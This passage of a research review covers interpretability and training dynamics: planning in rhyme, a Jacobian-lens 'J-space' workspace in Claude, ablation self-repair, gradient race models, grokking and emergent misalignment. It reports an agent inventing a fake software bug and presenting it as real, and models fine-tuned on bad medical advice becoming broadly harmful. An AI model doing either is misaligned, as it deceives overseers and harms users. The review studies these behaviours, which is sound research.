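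Later studies applied simpler methods to many more models, and their results conflict. *What's the plan? (2026)* covered 23 models with publicly available weights and between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. It used steering, which adds a pattern to a model's activations. Here the pattern was the average difference between the activations for texts with one planned ending and those for texts with another. Across all the models, steering early in the text could change the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Steering could also change the answers to questions.

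Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models at more than ten sizes in total. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, and did so more reliably in larger models. But when they used activation patching to test whether the models relied on that information, only Gemma-3-27B did.

The difference in method may explain the disagreement. A model that follows a rhyme injected by researchers can write towards a target, but it may rarely form one without intervention. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* is consistent with this explanation. Under its strict definition, a model plans only if one internal representation helps cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases. For example, a representation of "accountant" makes them write "an" instead of "a" just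 beforehand. With couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead. Steering them towards a planned word elicited some planning, with more in larger models.

Researchers also disagree about whether models plan longer answers in advance. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) describes some studies in which a model's activations reflect its course of reasoning before it writes any of it, and others that suggest such planning is unlikely.

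In all the rhyming studies, the plan is a word or a sound that the model holds for the length of a line. None of the studies identified a procedure that produces plans for other purposes. Comparing small and large models shows that larger models contain more information about the rhyme once trained, but not whether planning replaced improvisation. Testing that would require examining a single model at many stages of training.

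### A shared workspace in Claude

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026), a paper from Anthropic, reports a structure that a model uses for many kinds of task. The research drew on global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain has many specialised processes that mostly work separately. In this theory, a small amount of information enters a shared workspace where all of these processes can use it, and this is the information a person can report and reason with. The researchers looked for something similar, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and repeated the key experiments on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

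They began by looking for concepts that the model was in a position to put into words. At each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Call this list *h* after a given layer and *h*-final after the last one, where the model converts it into scores for the next token. The researchers measured how small changes in *h* affect *h*-final, both at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

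*J* = average of (change in *h*-final ÷ change in *h*).

If raising one number in *h* by 0.01 raises a number in *h*-final by 0.03 in one text and by 0.01 in another, the ratios are 3 and 1, and the corresponding entry in *J* is their average, 2. Averaging removes links that exist only in one text. Multiplying *h* by *J* and converting the result into token scores gives a list of the words that the activations tend to make the model produce, now or later. The researchers called this tool the Jacobian lens and called the part of the activations it picks out the J-space.

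Only about 25 words are active in the J-space at a time, and it accounts for no more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. Its contents are meaningful only in the middle layers, from a little over a third of the way through the network to shortly before the end. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 appeared in the J-space at successive depths, followed by the answer, 49.

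#### Swapping one concept for another

The researchers then swapped concepts in the J-space. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answers 8, and "spider" appears in the J-space although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced "spider" with "ant", the model answered 6. On 50 questions that require an unstated step like this, swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 54 per cent of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in the two larger models.

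To test whether swapping a concept works equally well outside the J-space, the researchers split the full activation pattern for each unstated concept into the part inside the J-space and the much larger part outside it. Swapping the part inside changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping the part outside changed the answer in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers also prevented the new concept from re-entering the J-space.

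Many different computations can use the same entry. After a swap from "France" to "China", the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps like this worked in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling their strength raised this to 101. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space, so the lens may not capture how the model represents them.

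The J-space also holds planned rhymes. The model was going to end a line with "the coming fight", but after "fight" was swapped for "light" in the J-space, it wrote "morning light". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, as expected if the model had planned the rhyme in advance. So a planned word and an unstated fact about spiders both pass through the J-space, which the separate rhyming studies could not have shown.

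#### What survives its removal

In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-space entries at every token, across a range of layers. They kept the entries for words the model was about to output, so that the removal would disrupt its internal reasoning and not just change its output. The strongest version reduced accuracy to nearly zero on the questions with an unstated step.

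The model kept almost all of its ability to answer multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, find an answer in a passage, judge whether a text was positive or negative, and recognise ungrammatical sentences. It became much worse at decoding simple ciphers, completing analogies, answering trivia questions without options, summarising, translating and writing sonnets, and performed well below an undamaged Haiku 4.5, the smaller model, on these tasks. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell less when it could write out its working, presumably because the text then carried intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have held.

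Most ordinary text prediction also continued as before. In another experiment, the researchers disabled the 1 per cent of attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) that best passed on the contents of the J-space. This changed the model's most likely next token at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent when they disabled random heads.

The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. After the swap, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, so it evidently has another way of keeping track of the language for that task.

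Much behaviour does not depend on the J-space, and the behaviour that does is unusually varied. Removing it impaired translation but not multiple-choice knowledge, so the division is not simply between reasoning and routine tasks. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model needs the J-space when it has to pass an intermediate result to whatever operation the context calls for, but they say they cannot predict which tasks will require this. Removal experiments also have limits, because removing part of a network can disrupt computations that merely pass through it.

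#### A shared channel or a planner?

The J-space holds concepts that other computations in the network write and read. Removing it impairs performance on ciphers, sonnets and multi-step questions together. A single procedure that did all the planning would explain this result, but so would thousands of separate heuristics that exchange concepts through the J-space in a common format.

The J-space and everything that uses it might together count as a general-reasoning component spread across the network, but showing this would require evidence of general-purpose search. The experiments reveal the intermediate concepts, but not a common method for getting from one to the next. Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge that the lens misses concepts without a single-token name and cannot show how the concepts it finds relate to one another.

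Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists outside Anthropic who helped develop the theory that inspired the work, wrote a commentary on it, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers, and Anthropic revised its report partly in response. This was a serious form of review, but not an independent replication.

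There is less evidence about training. Gurnee and colleagues compared a model trained only to predict text with the same model after further training had turned it into an assistant. They gave both models a message from a user who had taken 8,000 milligrams of the painkiller Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and whose pain had gone. Part-way through the message, before the user had asked for anything, the text predictor's J-space contained words such as "pain" and "now", while the assistant's contained "unsafe" and "dangerous".

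In another experiment, they trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when interrupted during a task and asked for them. The model then became more honest on uninterrupted tasks. On a test in which an agent had invented a software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means presenting the fake bug as real. Removing words about ethics and reflection from the J-space raised the score to 0.22. Training can therefore change behaviour by changing what the workspace contains. Neither comparison measured the separate change that Ruthenis predicted, in which more and more of a network's behaviour comes to depend on one component.

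## What counts as control over the rest of the model

A network's behaviour could come to depend increasingly on one component without that component gaining any power over the others. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* lists four things that might hold back a new general component: it gets little computation, it is rarely used, heuristics override it, and it is poorly directed. More computation and more frequent use would let the component produce more of the behaviour. Only the third item concerns its power over other components. The fourth concerns the reverse, how well the rest of the network uses the component.

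In a footnote, Ruthenis adds write access. He imagines a general system that can rewrite its own mental routines, and a second system above it whose only function is to delete the module for perfect Python programming whenever the first system builds it. The pair can do less than the first system alone, even though the first system's reasoning is intact. So a reasoner can be fully general and still not control the system it belongs to.

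### Four senses of control

Control may mean that a component produces a large share of a network's behaviour, prevails when it conflicts with other components, sets the goals they work towards, or changes how they work. When someone walks to work, for example, habit produces nearly all of the turns. Reasoning prevails over habit when the bridge is closed, sets a goal when the walker decides to go to the dentist instead, and changes a habit if the walker manages to stop turning left at the bakery for good. Producing a large share of the behaviour is only influence, while the other three are control in the stricter sense.

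A component can have one of these without the rest. In mixture-of-experts models, a small router selects which blocks of weights process each token. It affects almost every output, but it only scores the options and does no reasoning. A planner could be just as central without setting any goals. If every heuristic passed its problems to one planner, removing the planner would damage everything, but the heuristics would still determine its goals.

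A component with a veto can override the rest of the model whenever the two conflict, yet affect very few outputs. For example, if it tries to block one output in 10,000 and always succeeds, removing it changes only 0.01 per cent of outputs.

Control is hardest to recognise when a general reasoner leaves routine work to heuristics. Ruthenis writes that a general intelligence may defer to a learned heuristic, but only because its "outer cognitive loop" has decided that the heuristic suits the job. If an instinct suppresses general intelligence instead, he attributes this to the surrounding mind, not to general intelligence itself. On a routine input, the heuristic determines the output whether the reasoner has delegated the job or been overridden, so the two cases look the same. They differ when the heuristic is about to make a serious mistake that the reasoner can detect, because a reasoner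 that had delegated the job would step in, while an overridden one could not.

### How to measure each sense

Researchers can estimate how much of a network's behaviour depends on a component by removing it, running the network on ordinary inputs and counting how many outputs change. The estimate depends on the inputs, because a component that only vetoes certain outputs would seem to have no effect on a sample that gave it nothing to block.

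To measure precedence, researchers need inputs for which a planner and a heuristic would produce different outputs. The chess puzzles with "forgotten" solutions are close to this, since learned priors overrode look-ahead on them. Researchers can also create a conflict by patching the planner with its activations from a run that required a different answer. In both cases, they need to find out which output each component would produce, for example by training a probe on each or by disabling one to see what the other would do alone. They can't reliably use a language model's written reasoning instead, because it can differ from what determines the model's action.

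The planner doesn't necessarily control the network just because the network often follows its recommendations. A third component might compare the planner's recommendations with those of a rival component and pass on whichever looks better, so a good planner would often win even though the third component decides. To test for this, researchers could patch a bad recommendation into the planner. If the network follows the planner's good recommendations but rejects the bad one, the planner is useful but not in control.

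To test whether a component sets goals, researchers could patch it, leave the other components unchanged, and check whether they start working towards the new goal. The rhyming experiments did part of this. When researchers replaced "fight" with "light" inside Claude, the model wrote towards the new word. This shows how a target affects the model's writing once it is in place, but not which component put it there.

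Researchers would test for a lasting change by letting one component act on another, then disabling the first and checking whether the second still behaves differently. If the difference disappears, the first component was steering the second only while it was active. In a network whose weights stay fixed while it runs, any lasting effect must lie in text the model has written or in some other stored state.

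Two of these measures can diverge widely. In an invented example, researchers save an early and a late copy of a network during training and test both on 200 inputs for which its planner and its heuristics favour different outputs. The early copy produces the planner's output on 30 per cent of these inputs and the late copy on 75 per cent, but removing the planner changes only 10 per cent of ordinary outputs in both copies.

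Both results can be correct if conflicts are rare in ordinary use. Suppose they occur on 20 of 2,000 ordinary inputs. The planner decides 6 of them in the early copy and 15 in the late one, so removing it changes nine more outputs than before, or less than half a percentage point. The rest of the 10 per cent comes from inputs for which no heuristic has an answer. The planner has gained precedence over the heuristics but hardly any influence over the outputs. Whether that matters depends on whether the nine outputs concern, say, the placement of commas or the transfer of money. The planner's win rate could also have risen because the heuristics weakened while the planner stayed the same.

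### Self-repair after removal

The steady 10 per cent could be misleading, because removing one part of a language model often changes what other parts do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

Each layer of a transformer adds to a running total that becomes the token scores, so researchers can calculate a layer's direct effect, which is how much it adds directly to the score of the model's preferred token. To measure the layer's total effect, they remove it, let all the later layers respond, and see how far the score falls. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. One would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer may also deprive later layers of information they need.

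When McGrath and colleagues removed one attention layer, a later attention layer often added more to the score of the model's preferred token. Other late layers, which normally lower that score, lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, these responses restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. At that rate, a layer that directly adds 1 point appears to add only 0.3 when its contribution is measured by removing it. This model was trained without dropout, which researchers had suspected of causing such compensation. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which teaches it to cope without them.

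In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found similar compensation after removing single attention heads from several families of models running on general text. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overcorrected, and the model did better without the head.

Some of this repair happens without another component taking over. Before computing its scores, a transformer divides the running total by a measure of the total's size. Removing a head tends to shrink the total, so dividing by the smaller size leaves everything else larger. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they considered the figure rough. The result also depends on how researchers remove the head, which they may do by replacing its output with zeros, with its average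 output, or with its output on unrelated text. Zeros can disturb the size of the total most, and Rushing and Nanda suggested avoiding them or holding the divisor fixed.

### Backups and counterweights

The best-studied case of repair comes from GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads help supply the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three reduces the lead of the right name over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight other heads compensate for most of the loss by raising their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups does 1.9 times the damage expected from their separate effects.

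Gong and colleagues proved that tests on single components in an otherwise intact network can fail to distinguish an idle backup from an irrelevant part. They instead removed the three main heads, then looked for other heads whose removal now mattered more than before. Given one true backup and one other head, this method ranked the backup higher about 94 per cent of the time, against 67 per cent for the best method they tried that examined only the intact network. In 12 tests on a wider range of mechanisms, its ranking agreed with measured repair in 11, but only weakly. The average agreement was 0.12, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

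This blind spot matters for Ruthenis's weak general component. If the component acted only when the heuristics failed, it would be a backup, and removing it would change nothing on ordinary inputs. Researchers would have to disable the heuristics first to see its effect.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensating parts are not idle at all. They gave four models statements to judge as true or false and found that one or two neurons in each carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then turned the neurons' signal down gradually. A dose of 1 is the normal signal, 0 is neutral, and −1 is the signal for the opposite verdict. A backup that switched on when the signal was lost would keep its usual contribution down to some dose and then rise. Most of the later parts they measured instead followed a straight line:

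contribution = own part + (gain × dose).

With an own part of 1 and a gain of −3, for example, the contribution is −2 at the normal dose, 1 at the neutral dose and 4 at full reversal. Ahmad and colleagues call such a part a counterweight because it opposes the main neurons at the normal dose, and this opposition ends when their signal is removed. Of the 81 later parts they examined, 52 were counterweights, 16 reinforced the main neurons and 13 showed no reliable slope.

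The distinction affects how to read a removal test. Suppose a component adds 1 point to a score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.3. If a counterweight was already cancelling 0.7 of that point, 0.3 fairly measures the component's net effect. If a backup supplied 0.7 only after the removal, the component had been contributing the full point and the test understates its role.

Ahmad and colleagues tested the four models on only one task, at one token, and chose parts associated with words for truth and falsehood. They also returned to GPT-2 small's name task, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed a straight line, and all seven acted as counterweights. Both mechanisms may operate together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads one at a time from Pythia-410M, a small model, and found that the response of the backups grew while the existing suppression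 fell almost to zero.

Comparing copies from different stages of training is even harder, because compensation can change during training. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer has just written, even in intact models. In OLMo 7B, this pattern was absent 5 per cent of the way through training, had appeared by 21 per cent, and then strengthened. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) tracked a single attention head during further training on the name task and found that self-repair for that head increased steadily before shifting abruptly.

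The planner's influence in the invented example might therefore have grown. Suppose that, without backups, removing the early planner would change 20 per cent of outputs and removing the late planner would change 40 per cent. If backups restore half of the affected outputs in the early case and three-quarters in the late case, the measured effect is 10 per cent both times, even though the effect without backups has doubled.

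Researchers can reduce this problem by holding later components at their normal outputs while they remove the one under study. When Gong and colleagues froze the eight backup heads, the right name's lead fell by a further 0.57. But freezing also excludes any effect that the removed component normally has through later components, so it measures something narrower than the component's total effect. Conflict cases built from ordinary inputs avoid the difficulty if researchers can read both recommendations without disabling anything, because the network then runs intact.

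## How gradient descent divides influence between components

In the comments on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis expected SGD to give a general component more computation and more power over the rest of the model. A gradient step can't do either directly, because it only raises or lowers weights. But some of those weights determine how strongly the rest of the network responds to the component, so training can change the component's influence by adjusting them.

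### What a gradient step responds to

Suppose a component outputs a number *c*, and a weight *g*, the component's gain, multiplies that number before the network adds it to a total. If everything else in the network contributes *r*, then

total = *r* + *g* × *c*.

The slope of the loss with respect to the gain is

slope for *g* = slope for the total × *c*,

and a gradient step moves *g* in the opposite direction. Let the wanted total be 6, with *g* and *c* both equal to 1 and squared error as the loss. If the other components supply 4, the total is 5 and the slope for *g* is 2 × (5 − 6) × 1 = −2, so the step raises the gain. If they supply 5, the total is right, the slope is zero and the gain stays where it is. If they supply 6, the slope is 2 and the gain falls. The component's output is the same in all three cases, and the change in its gain depends on how much error the other components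 have left.

A component in a real network outputs a long list of numbers. To update the component's gain, gradient descent multiplies each number by the slope of the loss with respect to that number, adds up the results and averages them over the batch. The gain rises only if slightly more of the component's output would have lowered the average loss on those examples. The same rule applies in reinforcement learning, with higher reward in place of lower loss, although chance has a larger effect on which outputs precede a high reward.

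This calculation doesn't include the component's aim. If two planners pursue different goals but produce the same outputs on every training example, a gradient step changes their gains by the same amount. The step may change their inner weights differently, because an adjustment that improves one planner's output may not improve the other's, but those changes also affect the loss only through the planners' outputs. A planner that understood its own training could choose its outputs to influence that training, but its aim would still affect its gain only through those outputs.

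The rule is exact only for a separate gain and very small steps. A larger step can overshoot, and many training programs carry over part of their earlier steps. Components also share weights, so a step that improves one can strengthen another.

The same rule determines whether a planner takes precedence over heuristics. Suppose a planner and a heuristic disagree on ten training examples, the planner is right on eight of them, and the errors are all about the same size. If one gain sets the planner's influence on all ten, the eight outweigh the two, and the planner may come to prevail even where it is wrong. If the network can distinguish the two kinds of example, training can raise the planner's gain on the eight and lower it on the two. A planner can therefore gain broad precedence only if it rarely fails or if the network can't recognise the situations in which it fails.

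### A race between a planner and heuristics

A small model makes it possible to calculate how influence ends up divided. A network has to output 1 in each of *n* contexts. A shared pathway of strength *w* contributes in every context, as a planner might. Each context also has a specific pathway of its own, with strength *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, which contributes only there, like a heuristic. The loss is the sum of the squared errors:

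loss = (1 − *w* − *v*₁)² + … + (1 − *w* − *v*ₙ)².

Write *e*₁ for the error left in the first context, 1 − *w* − *v*₁, and likewise for the others. Each strength is the product of two equal weights, as if the signal had to pass through two layers, so *w* = *a* × *a*. The slope of the loss with respect to *w* is −2(*e*₁ + … + *e*ₙ), and the slope for either of its two weights is that number times the other weight, *a*. With very small steps, a limit called gradient flow, each weight therefore changes at the rate 2*a*(*e*₁ + … + *e*ₙ), and their product changes at the rate

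change in *w* = 4*w*(*e*₁ + … + *e*ₙ).

By the same calculation,

change in *v*₁ = 4*v*₁*e*₁.

Dividing each change by the current strength gives a percentage growth rate. The shared pathway's growth rate is the sum of all the specific pathways' growth rates, so *w* always changes by the same factor as the product of the specific strengths. In other words,

*w* ÷ (*v*₁ × *v*₂ × … × *v*ₙ) stays constant.

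With three contexts, the shared pathway's strength, *w*, grows eightfold in the time each specific pathway's strength doubles. If every strength starts at 0.01, then by the time the errors reach zero, *w* has grown by a factor of about 95, to about 0.95, and each specific pathway by a factor of about 4.6, to about 0.05.

If the specific pathways instead start at 0.5, as if the network had already learned half of each heuristic before the planner appeared, they need to grow by a factor of only 1.87 to remove the remaining error. Since 1.87 cubed is about 6.5, the shared pathway rises from 0.01 to about 0.07 and stays there. This example differs from the previous one only in the starting strengths. The contexts, the possible solutions and the quality of the shared pathway are the same.

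New contexts can reverse this result. If seven are added to the trained network, each with a specific pathway that starts at 0.01, their errors all strengthen the shared pathway. It grows so quickly that the output in the three old contexts overshoots to about 1.5, and the overshoot then shrinks the old specific pathways. The constant ratio is now about 8 × 10¹², and training ends with *w* at about 0.95 and every specific pathway at about 0.05. This includes the old ones, which had been at 0.93 and had almost solved their contexts by themselves.

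The shared pathway contributes output that makes the other pathways redundant, and the training program then lowers their weights. The shared pathway gains influence this way although it can't change any weights itself. It still can't set another pathway's goal or alter how that pathway works.

These results depend heavily on each strength being a product of two weights. If each were a single weight, the difference between *w* and the sum of the specific strengths would stay constant instead. The shared pathway would end at about 0.75 when all three contexts start level and at about 0.38 when the specific pathways start at 0.5. With a product, a pathway grows faster the stronger it already is, which magnifies both the advantage of serving several contexts and the advantage of starting early.

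The model also assumes that the shared pathway solves every context without any added disadvantage. If it gets one of three contexts backwards, subtracting *w* where it should add it, its growth rate becomes *e*₁ + *e*₂ − *e*₃. If all the pathways start at 0.01, *w* then ends at one third instead of 0.95. The specific pathways supply the remaining two thirds in the two contexts where the shared one helps. In the third context, the specific pathway has to reach four thirds, because one third of its output cancels the shared pathway's. A planner that is right in most situations and wrong in some can therefore end up with a much smaller share than its success rate would imply.

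### Pathways that many tasks share

*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) derives the advantage of sharing for a larger class of networks. These networks are linear except for gates, which turn paths on or off for each input. The gradient for a weight is a sum over all the paths through it, so a weight on many paths learns faster, other things being equal.

Saxe and colleagues simulated a network with seven input domains and seven output domains, in which a shared middle layer carried information from any input domain to any output domain. They trained it on only 28 of the 49 possible routes, pairing each input domain with four output domains. The middle layer took part in all 28 routes, but each input or output layer took part in only four. The middle layer's weights grew larger than the others by a factor of √7, or about 2.6. The trained network also handled the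 other 21 routes perfectly, because it had learned to translate every input domain into the same internal code, that every output layer could decode.

The network could have solved its trained routes without such a code by giving each route its own path. Saxe and colleagues calculated how fast both kinds of solution develop. With ten input and ten output domains and equal starting strengths, a fully shared middle layer learns 100 times as fast as a dedicated one, and the outer layers learn ten times as fast. If a network contains both shared and dedicated paths, the shared paths remove the error first and dominate.

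The shared solution reliably became dominant only when training covered about 40 per cent of the routes and the starting weights were small. Similar networks trained on altered pictures of handwritten digits and everyday objects also needed about 40 per cent before they did well on untrained routes. With large random starting weights, the networks still learned the trained routes but formed no common code and failed on the others, because they could fit the training data using the random connections they started with.

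The researchers also set the gates by hand, so the experiments don't show whether a network would learn when to send a problem through the shared path. The shared part is a common code, more like the J-space than a planner. The mathematics doesn't rule out a planner that serves many tasks, but a partly formed one might have little useful output for training to strengthen.

In *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition*, Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues proposed a related explanation for language models, in which gradients shared by many examples lead to solutions that generalise. They tested it on the emergence of circuits, the internal mechanisms that carry out particular computations.

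### When other components have removed the error

The shared pathway that stops at 0.07 is an example of gradient starvation, in which one component loses training signal because others have already removed most of the error. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to describe how the most frequent features in a network slow the learning of rarer ones.

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) formally defines one feature as starving another if making the first stronger in the data lowers the fully trained network's response to the second. The paper uses the logarithmic loss, which is also used to train language models. With this loss, the training signal from an example is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. A heuristic that raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.99 therefore cuts the signal for every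 other component on that example to a fiftieth, even if another component reaches the same answer by better reasoning.

The researchers' simplest demonstration trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two groups of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network used both coordinates and drew a curved boundary. The researchers then moved the points slightly, so that a vertical line just fitted between the groups. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to some of the points. None of longer training, weight decay, dropout or a different optimisation method restored the curve.

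A penalty on large output scores, which Pezeshki and colleagues called spectral decoupling, did work. It keeps the network from becoming so confident based on one feature that the others receive no training signal. A developer could therefore change which components grow by changing the loss, without adding data.

Pezeshki and colleagues proved their central result only for two features, two classes and a network so wide that its internal features barely change during training, though they also ran experiments with more ordinary networks. They noted that starvation can be useful, since a neglected feature might only have helped the network memorise noise. Critics of the claim that training will strengthen a general component cite starvation, because heuristics may leave little error on familiar tasks for that component to reduce.

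### The cost of a circuit

Grokking happens after training error has fallen nearly to zero, so something must favour the general rule even though memorisation already gives the right answers.

Pope (2022) argued in *Hypothesis* that gradient descent favors general circuits because they make predictions on more of the training data. If one circuit handles two examples, both examples strengthen it, while two narrow circuits would each be strengthened by only one. About two weeks later, *Favorite / most obscure research on understanding DNNs?* (Hebbar, 2022) asked for overlooked work, and Pope recommended his own post but said he was not certain that the hypothesis was correct.

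The race model includes Pope's effect, because the shared pathway's growth rate depends on the sum of the errors from all the contexts. Once the specific pathways have solved their contexts, no error remains to make the shared pathway grow. Pope's argument therefore better explains why a general circuit might overtake narrow ones early in training than why one would replace them later.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, looked for the later cause in weight decay. A circuit is efficient, in their sense, if it produces large output scores from small weights. The training program minimises

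loss on the examples + *α* × ½ × (size of the weights)²,

where *α* sets the strength of the decay. In an invented case, a memorising circuit needs weights of size 3 for a certain level of confidence and a general circuit needs weights of size 2. The second term is then 4.5*α* for the memorising circuit and 2*α* for the general one. Gradient descent can lower the total by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the other, even if no prediction changes.

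In the race model, each pathway's strength is the product of two equal weights. Their squares add up to twice that product, so the weight decay penalty is proportional to the total strength, *w* + *v*₁ + … + *v*ₙ. To serve three contexts, the specific pathways together need three units of strength, while the shared pathway needs one. Decay therefore keeps moving strength into the shared pathway, even if the specific ones started at 0.5 and no new contexts arrive. Suppose instead that the shared pathway is harder to run and its penalty per unit of strength is five times as large. Decay then favours the specific pathways if there are fewer than five contexts and the shared pathway if there are more.

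Varma and colleagues predicted a similar tipping point for real networks, a critical dataset size at which a memorising circuit and a general circuit are equally efficient. A memorising circuit needs larger weights as it stores more examples, while a general circuit already handles new examples. They tested this mainly on single-layer transformers that learned to add whole numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. To measure memorisation alone, they trained networks on random answers, which follow no rule. The weights these networks needed for a given confidence grew with the size of the dataset, but the weights needed by networks that had learned the general rule did not.

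The theory also predicted behaviour that nobody had reported before. A network that had learned the rule went back to memorising when the researchers continued training it on a small enough part of the data, and the strength of the decay did not affect how small that part had to be. Near this threshold, at least 6 of 200 runs ended with a mixture of the two circuits and middling accuracy on new examples. Training may therefore produce a network in which a general circuit and a narrow one both contribute to the output.

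Starting strength matters here too, but mostly for timing. Varma and colleagues built a simulation in which each circuit's strength is the product of two weights, as in the race model, and started the general circuit much weaker. It hardly grew for the first 2,500 steps and then replaced the memorising circuit. When they made the general circuit less efficient than the memorising one, it never grew. When the two circuits learned equally fast, the network generalised from the beginning, with no delayed jump.

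Varma and colleagues' work on grokking is the best experimental support for a mechanism of the kind that Ruthenis needs, in which a general circuit starts small, contributes little and later takes over from narrow ones. But the case they studied is quite different from his. Grokking can occur without weight decay, though more slowly, so they called their explanation incomplete. The general circuit in their experiments is a method for one kind of sum, which takes very few resources compared with any planner. Their explanation for the sudden jump also requires two distinct groups of circuits with nothing in between, whereas they expected realistic tasks to involve many circuits with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies, each contributing a different ability.

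*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* gives a reason to expect narrow circuits to persist. On its account, once training has found a reasonably good strategy, refining it usually lowers the loss more easily than building a new one, even a simpler one, so training will more often produce combinations of shallow circuits. The race model can't settle whether training would build a general mechanism, because it starts with one, the shared pathway, already in place. It describes only how training divides influence between existing mechanisms.

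### General and narrow misalignment

Research into emergent misalignment provides a test on a different scale, in large language models. Emergent misalignment happens when developers fine-tune a model (train it further on a smaller dataset) on harmful examples from one field, and the model becomes harmful in unrelated fields too. A narrow solution, such as giving bad answers only to medical questions, would fit the training data, yet models usually learn a general one.

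Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Narrow misalignment is hard emergent misalignment is easy*, compared the narrow and general solutions. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general ones. Mixing in good advice from other fields did not produce a model that reliably gave bad advice only on medicine. General misalignment still appeared when only a sixth of the data was bad. It disappeared only at a dilution of one to twelve, but by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time.

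The researchers had to penalize any change in the model's predictions outside medicine to obtain the narrow solution. The model then gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. So the model could represent the narrow solution, which left open why ordinary training didn't find it.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues made three kinds of small addition to one layer of an otherwise unchanged model, and trained a general and a narrow version of each. The simplest was a single pattern added to the activations. They rescaled each version and measured how much it reduced the loss at different sizes. The general solution reached a lower loss with smaller weights, which makes it more efficient in roughly Varma and colleagues' sense. Its performance also deteriorated more slowly when they added random noise to it. A model that had learned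 the narrow solution reverted to the general one when they removed the penalty and continued training.

The general model's lower loss is surprising, because a model that is bad only on medical questions should fit bad medical advice just as well. One of the researchers suggested in the comments that the narrow model needs an internal test for whether a question is medical, and that the test sometimes fails. Because the loss is logarithmic, even rare failures can raise the average a lot. For example, if the general model always gives the recorded bad answer a probability of 0.5, its average loss is 0.69. If the narrow model gives that answer a probability of 0.6 on 95 per cent of questions but only 0.001 on the 5 per cent where the test fails, its average loss is 0.83, even though its average probability is higher.

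A commenter objected that models are very good at recognising medical questions and could treat doubtful ones as medical. Another commenter thought the explanation was more general. In their experience, changing a model's overall behaviour takes less data and training than teaching it a conditional rule, such as giving good answers only when a password is present. The researcher who proposed the faulty-test explanation did not claim to have confirmed it. The group's measurements show that the general solution is more efficient, but not why.

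By contrast, repeated training on very small datasets (about four examples, or 15 to 25 with a larger addition) could produce a narrowly misaligned model, though it gave bad medical advice much less often. This resembles the critical dataset size in grokking, but Turner, Soligo and colleagues did not test whether the cause is the same.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule in a separate attempt to find a better narrow solution. They found no strong runs that kept the model better aligned in general at a similar or lower training loss. They also found that a model's activations before the harmful fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used artificial tasks to control what data a model was originally trained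 on. On a harder task, the spread from one field to others depended on earlier exposure to the unwanted behaviour.

These results suggest that fine-tuning strengthens a broad disposition that earlier training has already built. In the race model, the shared pathway has a head start, while the specific one has to be built from nothing, including a test for when to act. But "general" here means only that the behaviour appears in many fields. Adding a single pattern to one layer can produce it, and that pattern does no planning. The experiments support the claim that gradient descent will reuse a broad component when one is available and easy to strengthen. A planner would be broad, but nobody has measured whether it would be easy to strengthen.

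### Experts that improve because they are used

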